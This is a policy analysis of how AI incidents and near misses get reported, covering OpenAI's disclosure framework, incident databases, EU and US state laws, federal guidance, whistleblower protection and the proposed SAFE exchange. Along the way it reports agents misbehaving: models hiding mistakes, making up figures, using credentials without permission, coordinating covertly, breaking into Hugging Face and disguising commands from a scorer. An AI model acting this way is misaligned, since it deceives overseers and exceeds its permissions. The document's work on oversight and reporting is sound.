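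No public account credits an employee's report with exposing any of the four failures. Employees may still have noticed problems, as a team at OpenAI did with the message board in May. A successful report may also lead to a fix that outsiders never hear about. Four well-known cases are a poor sample because they leave out failures that nobody has found or that a company has kept to itself.

Victims are a good source of warnings only when the harm is obvious. Hugging Face, which has a security team, had intruders in its servers, while the wiki's moderator and the Philadelphia website received what looked like ordinary spam. Someone who receives one odd form or a page of links has little reason to suspect an AI company, so discovering small failures depends almost entirely on the company's own logs and whether anyone reads them.

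### OpenAI's disclosure system

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the system as a first step towards common industry standards.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour and ask for it to be made public. Senior safety and alignment staff then consider what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. They put each case on one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs minor investigation. Complex cases have no timetable.

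OpenAI can publish a case before it has finished investigating or found a fix, which is sensible because other developers may be running models with the same problem. But it has no deadline for cases that may require it to notify an outside party or begin a wider safety review, which would presumably have included the break-in at Hugging Face. This is roughly the reverse of Project Zero's approach, which sets the shortest deadline for flaws that are already hurting people. Complex investigations take longer, but a short first notice followed by a fuller report would allow for that, much as Europe's rules for exploited software flaws do.

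An employee who flags a case also has no control over whether it is published, since OpenAI's technical staff decide that. If they decline, outsiders will not know the case existed. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing how many cases employees flag and how many it discloses.

It published six cases with the announcement, described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*:

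- An unreleased model added instructions to the summaries it used to continue its own work, telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user.
- A model looking for earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission. When that failed, it made up the figures.
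- A model that had worked out an answer about lakes uploaded it to the internet so that it could cite a source.
- Agents used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents told to work only with local files shared them through a public website.

None of these seems to have done much harm, and they would probably never have made the news if OpenAI had not published them. They are still useful warnings. The message board appeared before the Hugging Face attack, and a developer that had read about the board in May could have checked whether its own agents were sharing a package store.

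To give that sort of warning, the system will have to work much faster than OpenAI has in the past. The model uploaded its answer about lakes in October 2025. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it 114 days later. The company also says the six cases are not a full account of what it knows and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

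### What public databases miss

People outside AI companies who want to study AI failures will probably start with a public database. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, lets anyone submit links to published accounts, and its editors group accounts of the same event under one number. The OECD's news monitor uses AI to summarise and classify the stories it finds.

Automation lets the OECD cover far more news than a few editors could, but it has also produced duplicate and inaccurate entries on the German wiki incident. The posts began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the incident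 with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says was unrelated. Anyone who counted entries would find three incidents over several years instead of one, and would have trouble separating that one from the Hugging Face attack.

Better editing could correct these mistakes, but it could not add events that never reached the press. A near miss appears in a database built on news only if somebody at the company notices it, the company discloses it, and a journalist thinks it worth a story. To take invented numbers, if a company notices half of its near misses and discloses a tenth of those, and the press covers half of the ones disclosed, only 2.5% will appear. Serious harm can reach the press even if the company doesn't notice or disclose it, because the victim may go public, as Hugging Face did.

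Taking cases directly from companies helps with this but introduces another bias. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, so the difference doesn't mean that its agents misbehave seven times as often. A company that published nothing would have had no incidents in this count, however its agents behaved. METR also obtained two incidents from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity, so some companies will disclose failures if they aren't named.

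## What must AI companies report, and how are insiders protected or paid?

Jonathan Snow, an emergency-services official, testified at a California state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The outcomes differed mostly because of a few words in each law.

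### What the laws require

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and bills on the subject have stalled in Congress, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains. Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act imposes a general duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

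| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Largely as in California |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Largely as in California |
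| First report due | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Near misses | No | Only some deception by a model | Largely as in California |
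| Internal use | Unclear for models not yet released | Yes, at the same thresholds | Largely as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California also requires large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers must send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The summaries are the closest the law comes to collecting warnings before anyone is hurt, but each company assesses itself. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's backers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California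 State Assembly.

LexBlog notes that California's public-records law does not apply to these reports. Cal OES will publish an anonymised summary each year. As with ASRS, confidentiality should make companies more candid, but other developers will learn only what the summary contains.

A legal duty to report makes staying silent more expensive, but not by much in California, where a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If the state had a 50% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine would be $500,000, which could easily be less than the cost of the bad publicity from reporting it. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million.

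### Why California did not require a report

*California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two count only if they cause death or bodily injury: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion.

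The remaining definition does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. The definition could cover the agents in July, since METR found that some had disguised their commands, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could reply that agents trying to fool an automatic scorer do not show a materially increased risk of a billion-dollar disaster. Snow's testimony suggests that officials read the definition narrowly.

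The EU's AI Act doesn't mention cyberattacks in its definition of a serious incident either. A break-in would count under the Act only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to property. The code of practice fits the case much better because it requires serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, to be reported within five days. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

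OpenAI's notification does not prove that the law required one, since a company may report out of caution. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and one of the two models in the attack was never meant for release. GovAI adds that the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Other AI companies might therefore not hear about the flaw, even if an EU official reads OpenAI's report.

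The other well-known failures of 2026 are even further from California's threshold. Neither the posts on the German wiki nor the false tip to the Philadelphia police caused an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

### The voluntary federal practices

The October 2026 federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, uses a much broader definition. In it, NIST (technical standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

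The agencies define a control incident as a significant breach of the operator's policies or oversight that nobody told the agent to commit, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The break-in at Hugging Face clearly qualifies as a control incident, and the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet in May probably does too. The operator's policies can be "explicit or implicit", so the false police tip could qualify even though Claude's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. No sensible operator wants a model to send invented evidence to a murder investigation. The word "significant" gives companies more room to decide that an event doesn't count, and the agencies have postponed creating a common severity score.

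The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it, so a prompt injection, such as commands hidden in a web page, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary on its own are different events, though they can produce similar headlines. They also need different fixes, so it is useful to count them separately. But a company may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, and a person whose data an agent leaks suffers the same harm either way. It would be safest for companies to report an incident before they classify it.

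*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies advise companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But these practices are voluntary, so victims cannot force companies to follow them.

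According to the National Law Review, a company reporting to government should first meet its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It can then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre, CAISI, and to a security centre at the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Companies should also set up a channel for reports from outsiders, though this would not have helped the German wiki's moderator, who had no way of knowing which company to contact.

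CAISSI does not regulate AI companies, just as NASA does not regulate aviation. But it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A company might reasonably wonder whether its report would stay out of politics. CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is small, but more than three times what NASA pays to process pilots' reports.

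The practices also call for detailed logs and frank reports on what went wrong. Hoefer warns that such a report could help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. The National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This is sensible for one company, but it could keep the findings from everyone else, as has happened in cyber insurance. Congress gave CIRCIA reports protection from lawsuits, but agencies cannot create the same protection through voluntary guidance.

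### What the White House has required since

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has taken a harder tone than the agencies. On 9 October it called disclosing and repairing incidents a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. It named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

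At its first formal meeting six days later, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. But on 17 October the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

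In November, task force officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* instead describes leniency for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, so it is unclear whether an AI developer would benefit if its own agent caused an incident.

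On 3 December, companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls. The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include reporting incidents to the government. So the task force seems to have demanded reports but not yet made a rule that defines an incident, sets a deadline and imposes a penalty. Its recommendations are due around the middle of February 2027. If a federal standard follows, Cal OES can accept compliance with it instead of reporting under California's rules.

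### Protection for people inside the company

All these schemes depend on the company to recognise and report an incident. An employee may disagree with the company's decision, or know something managers don't want to hear.

SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

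SB 53's main weakness is that it protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers may be the first to notice an AI agent where it shouldn't be, but probably doesn't qualify. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report legal violations.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers far more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. People can report straight to an authority, and they can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI developers in November 2025.

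US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide and let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would also stop employers from using contracts to take these rights away.

Some companies also make their own promises to employees who raise concerns. In 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and later that year published its policy on raising concerns, which offers an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. In its July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees read the rules before deciding whether to speak and lets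 outsiders notice if the company weakens them, but the company still decides whether it has followed them.

### When the hazard breaks no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

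Suppose, for example, that an engineer noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026, told a manager, got no useful response and wrote to a government agency. The agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, and it would have been hard to name a law that the company had violated.

| Protection | Reports covered | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaches of SB 53, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless risk was part of their job and the danger looked catastrophic |
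| EU directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Only with reason to suspect a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Federal violations, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Perhaps, if the danger seemed specific enough |
| Company policy | Whatever the company chooses | Probably for the report to the manager, less certainly for the one to the agency |

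Employees may therefore have the least protection when their warnings are most useful, before the danger is obvious. The federal bill's wording would protect more of these early warnings, though not every complaint about a company's plans. An employee would still have to guess how a court would interpret "substantial and specific".

### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

Protection can at best leave an insider no worse off than before, and it often fails to do that. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has also offered rewards. If an insider volunteers original information about a violation of securities law, and it leads to an enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the insider 10–30% of the money it collects. Insiders can report anonymously through a lawyer.

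The SEC's largest whistleblower award, made in May 2023, was almost $279 million. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people. The money comes from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties, so none of it is taken from their victims.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. It studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can keep part of the money it recovers. Such rewards are much more likely in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in industries where these rewards were rarely available.

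Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Later studies have better comparisons. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used court rulings that made rewards under the False Claims Act more or less attractive in different parts of the country. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, and a larger share of them settled. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimated that the SEC's programme made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely at the companies it affected most.

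These results are fairly persuasive evidence about fraud but weaker evidence about hazards, because fraud usually leaves false records that investigators can check, while experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

### Do awards bring false claims or bypass managers?

In 2014, Britain's financial regulators decided not to copy the American programme. They saw no evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports, and they worried about malicious claims and damage to companies' internal reporting channels. Much of the better research has been published since then.

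Large rewards attract weak reports, as curl's bounty did. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from just two people. It made about one award for every 530 tips, though many of the others may have been honest or still under investigation. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards. False accusations seem to be a smaller problem than one might expect from the number of bad tips, because the SEC pays only after enforcement succeeds. In the study by Dey and colleagues, the share of lawsuits that settled rose, whereas a large number of false claims would have lowered it.

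The fear that employees will skip their managers has some basis in the law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC programme's own protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover someone who tells only their employer. The SEC tries to counteract this by treating an employee who reports internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days as if they had contacted it on the date of the internal report. Using internal channels can also increase the award.

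In several annual reports, the SEC has found that roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders it paid had first raised the problem at work. Award winners are not typical of all tipsters, but half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample also reported internally first. Many insiders seem to report outside the organisation because their employer did not act.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, found that rewards made participants more likely to report wrongdoing. It found no sign that money displaced their moral motives, which is another worry about paying whistleblowers, since most act from a sense of duty. Unlike many whistleblowers, however, the participants were not risking their careers.

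### Could awards work for AI?

An employee of an AI company can already claim an SEC whistleblower award if the company deceives investors about safety and pays a large enough penalty. These awards may become more relevant as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026.

Extending awards to AI safety laws would be harder because the penalties are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, and the SEC's formula pays nothing until penalties exceed $1 million. Even without that minimum, an insider could receive at most 30% of the fine, or $300,000. If reporting carried a 20% chance of ending a career worth another $2 million, the expected loss would be $400,000, more than even a guaranteed award of $300,000. With a European fine of $300 million, the same formula would pay $30–90 million, and a 2% chance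 of the smallest award would be worth $600,000, enough to cover the expected loss.

A reward set as a percentage of a penalty pays nothing when the hazard breaks no law. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for reporting any serious hazard that independent experts confirm, much as companies pay for reports of software flaws. This would reward warnings about near misses, but it would require experts to sort the reports and a rule for hazards on which they disagree. An employee might also hide a problem from colleagues who could fix it, or even create one, to collect the reward. The government could reduce these risks by paying only people who first gave the company a short time to respond and by excluding anyone who caused the hazard.

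SEC rules mostly exclude compliance and audit staff from whistleblower awards, because finding problems is already their job. A similar rule at an AI company would probably exclude its safety researchers. They are the employees SB 53 is most likely to protect, and often the ones best able to recognise a hazard.

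## What would a shared reporting system for AI need?

An AI company that narrowly avoids causing harm has no established way to warn everyone who might make the same mistake. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a proposal for one, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

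### The SAFE proposal

The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations. The alliance started on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the proposal to NASA's ASRS in an interview for Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

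Members would report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, or that breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and a system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. The operator would still have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

| Deadline | What the member does |
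|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also quotes a large exception to the 30-day deadline. Publication would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company would have many grounds for delay.

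Members would preserve evidence such as prompts, records of the AI agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. SAFE would hold the confidential reports and look for failures that recur across companies. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended configurations for anyone to use, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

SAFE would offer no legal protection. The draft leaves regulators and victims with all their legal rights, and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter article, points out that a claimant's lawyer could demand the records a company preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance, and the best-known incidents of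 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments.

### What the largest developers already share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, that lets signatories share information about risks specific to the most advanced models.

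The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as a method for stealing a model. It also covers worrying capabilities, which may include skill at cyberattacks or at acting autonomously, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. An agent that almost escaped from a test doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Its developer could share the flaw it exploited, but the most useful lesson might be that staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

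The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. In slides for a government workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warned against rules under which sharing a finding accidentally triggers a legal duty to report it. One of its issue briefs explains that sharing depends heavily on trust and loses its value if participants fear exposure. The concern is fair, because a company that has to consult its lawyers before warning a competitor will warn it later or not at all. But an agreement among signatories does little for a small company outside it that runs the same kind of agent, unless somebody passes the warning on.

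### Other designs

Shrishak's 2023 proposal is the closest to aviation's system. People who build and use AI systems would report near misses voluntarily and confidentially, without being punished. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has proposed a reporting hub. A single place to send reports would have helped the moderator of the German wiki.

Wei and Heim reviewed earlier research and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. They then studied their nine industries for lessons the United States could apply to AI. Comparing SAFE with the scheme it resembles on these seven choices shows how much the two differ.

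| Choice | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Mainly organisations, to SAFE |
| Type of event | Any aviation safety concern | Security failures and misbehaviour by AI agents |
| How close to harm | Anything short of an accident | Incidents and certain near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Members agree to report |
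| Reporter's identity | NASA removes it | Confidential, but the member may have to publish its own account |
| What happens next | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | Notices to victims, analysis and recommended safeguards |

GovAI would instead change the reporting laws in American states and the EU. Its brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

- Require reports of near misses.
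- Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
- Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
- Require plans for repairs, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

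The first two would probably have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May. California's threshold did not cover even the attack on Hugging Face.

### Is there a neutral recipient?

NASA was a good place for pilots to report their mistakes because it neither punished pilots nor competed with airlines. The Linux Foundation promises that no single company or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. An industry group also has engineers who understand the systems, and this one produced a draft about a week after it formed.

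But the alliance's members include companies that develop AI and companies that sell protection against it. A developer might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to a body whose analysts could work for a rival or a supplier. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who described his own ASRS report for CircleID, argues that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA.

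Accascina, a former UN official, would let public bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without seeing confidential reports. He warns against bringing these bodies in later. By the end of a pilot phase, SAFE's founders would already have settled what counts as an incident. The United States began handing the management of internet names to a private body in 1998, and by his account the arrangement did not gain international legitimacy until 2016.

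A government agency would avoid the commercial conflicts but could have political ones, which companies may already worry about with CAISI, NIST's AI centre. The best recipient would probably be a small independent body with its own analysts, secure public funding and a legal ban on revealing who sent a report. ASRS runs cheaply, so money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Getting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree would be harder, and Billings's experience with the FAA suggests getting their agreement before the system opens.

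### Is there a penalty to waive?

A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspension, but an AI developer has no licence to suspend, and most AI near misses break no law. Developers worry more about lawsuits, lost customers and bad headlines, which no regulator can waive. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of CircleID's article, also doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's escapes.

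SAFE's 30-day public account gives companies more reason to stay silent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a near miss would cost a company $20 million if outsiders exposed it, but $5 million if the company had already reported it. There is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out, and a report costs $100,000 to prepare. A confidential report would save the company an average of 10% of $15 million, or $1.5 million, so it should report. If the report became public, the company would lose $5.1 million, including the cost of preparing the report, to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. It would do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery exceeded 25.5%. A promise of confidentiality is therefore worth much less if publication follows a month later.

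Lawmakers can still offer developers incentives to report. California and the EU can now fine developers that fail to report serious incidents, so leniency for a late but candid report would have some value. A law can also limit how people use a report without excusing the incident it describes, as Congress did for cyberattack reports under CIRCIA.

The safe harbour that GovAI wants to test could bar regulators and claimants from using a company's report as evidence. To qualify, the company would have to report promptly, warn anyone at risk and keep its logs. Victims could still sue using other evidence, and reckless companies would get no protection. Employees would need a separate guarantee, because they fear being fired by their employer.

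### Can anyone detect an event without a report?

In principle, AI agents are easier to monitor than pilots. Boitano compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can record everything the agent does. Investigators with that record would not have to rely on anyone's memory.

But the company owns the recorder and decides whether to look at it. Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, and that a body relying on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no such leverage. He described a case at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, in which a firewall flagged suspicious activity. The team assumed it was an ordinary security problem, and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records. They mentioned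 it as an anecdote in a much longer paper.

GovAI's recommendations on attribution and data would help. If Hugging Face had been able to identify OpenAI's agents on 13 July, when it cut them off, the two companies wouldn't have needed another week to realise they were investigating the same attack. An agent might remove an identifying label it controls, so the company's network should add the label.

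Random inspections could supply some of the leverage that radar gives the FAA. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tests a month and an agent breaks out of its limits in five of them. An inspector who reads the logs of 50 random tests has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. Over a year of monthly inspections, the chance rises to about 95%. This assumes the inspector recognises a breach, which may be hard when agents disguise their commands. Still, by reading 5% of the logs, an inspector could make it risky for a company to hide a recurring problem.

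### Can a report hide its sender when so few could have sent it?

Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. Any one report to ASRS could have come from thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a description of an unusual test might identify one of them. If only two companies run that kind of test, a reader has an even chance of guessing which one sent the report. An engineer is even easier to identify, because a manager may know that only three people looked at the relevant log. Small railways had the same problem with close-call reporting.

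In a confidential scheme, the difficulty arises only when the recipient warns others. Companies have still shared some cases this way, including the two that METR published without naming the companies.

A scheme that covered more AI systems would also make reporters harder to identify. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents, not just on the largest developers' products. By early 2026, people had released and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and a report about a widely used tool could come from almost anyone. There are also strong safety reasons to include these systems. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. AI companies' monitoring might not detect such a worm.

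When one of the largest developers reports an incident, the recipient could first issue an urgent alert that describes the faulty setup, such as a package server with a route to the internet, but leaves out what the agent did. It could publish the full account once several companies had reported something similar. Some events will remain unique, so the recipient would also need a date after which it publishes anyway, with fewer details.

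### Can staff recognise a near miss?

A pilot can see on an instrument when the plane has strayed from its assigned altitude. Some limits on AI agents are just as clear. If an agent downloads a web page during a test that is supposed to have no internet access, people can tell that something has gone wrong without understanding how AI works.

Other warnings look trivial. Hoefer explains how Claude came to submit visa applications to the State Department. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, but the copy failed to load, so it found and submitted the real one. Before the first application, an engineer would have seen only a broken practice page, which is usually just a nuisance. The on-call staff did not think even the message board in OpenAI's package server was a reason to stop a test.

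Staff therefore need a list of specific warning signs, much as Macrae recommended for hospitals. It might include an agent that finds a working password, agents that leave each other messages, and a task that turns out to be impossible. The first report should be short. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a memorandum from an American research organisation, recommends a form with few fields, limited to what the reporter thinks contributed to the near miss. It also warns that it may take years to develop a culture in which people report readily. SAFE's long list of evidence is useful to investigators, but the company should collect it after an employee has made the first report. Expert analysts can then decide which reports matter.

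### Is there a fix that others can adopt?

When an aviation chart shows the wrong altitude, its publisher can correct it for everyone. But when an AI model uses access it should never have gained, there is "no patch to issue", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The same model may behave differently next time, and another company's model may not do it at all.

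However, much of what went wrong at OpenAI was outside the model. The package server had a route to the internet, some of the tasks were impossible, and an alert did not stop the test. Any developer could check for these problems without knowing how OpenAI's models work. SAFE's reviews would cover monitoring, human decisions and suppliers as well as models, which seems right.

When the problem is the model's behaviour, companies can share a test instead of a fix. One developer describes the situation that provoked the behaviour, and the others measure how often their own agents behave the same way in it. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

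A fix can be known and still go unused. Controllers at Reagan National proposed moving the helicopter route, but their proposal was not adopted. SAFE could recommend safeguards but would have little power over a company that ignored them. GovAI proposes that governments follow up on repairs at the company that had the incident. For serious hazards, it would be worth also requiring every developer that receives an alert to reply with what it has changed or why it has changed nothing.

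### Can lessons be public without helping attackers or rivals?

ASRS makes its database and newsletter available to everyone, and Accascina wants a system for AI to do the same, keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public. Exceptions to publication would be narrow and temporary, with documented reasons that someone else could review. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. He fears that otherwise the company could quietly start treating embarrassment as a safety risk.

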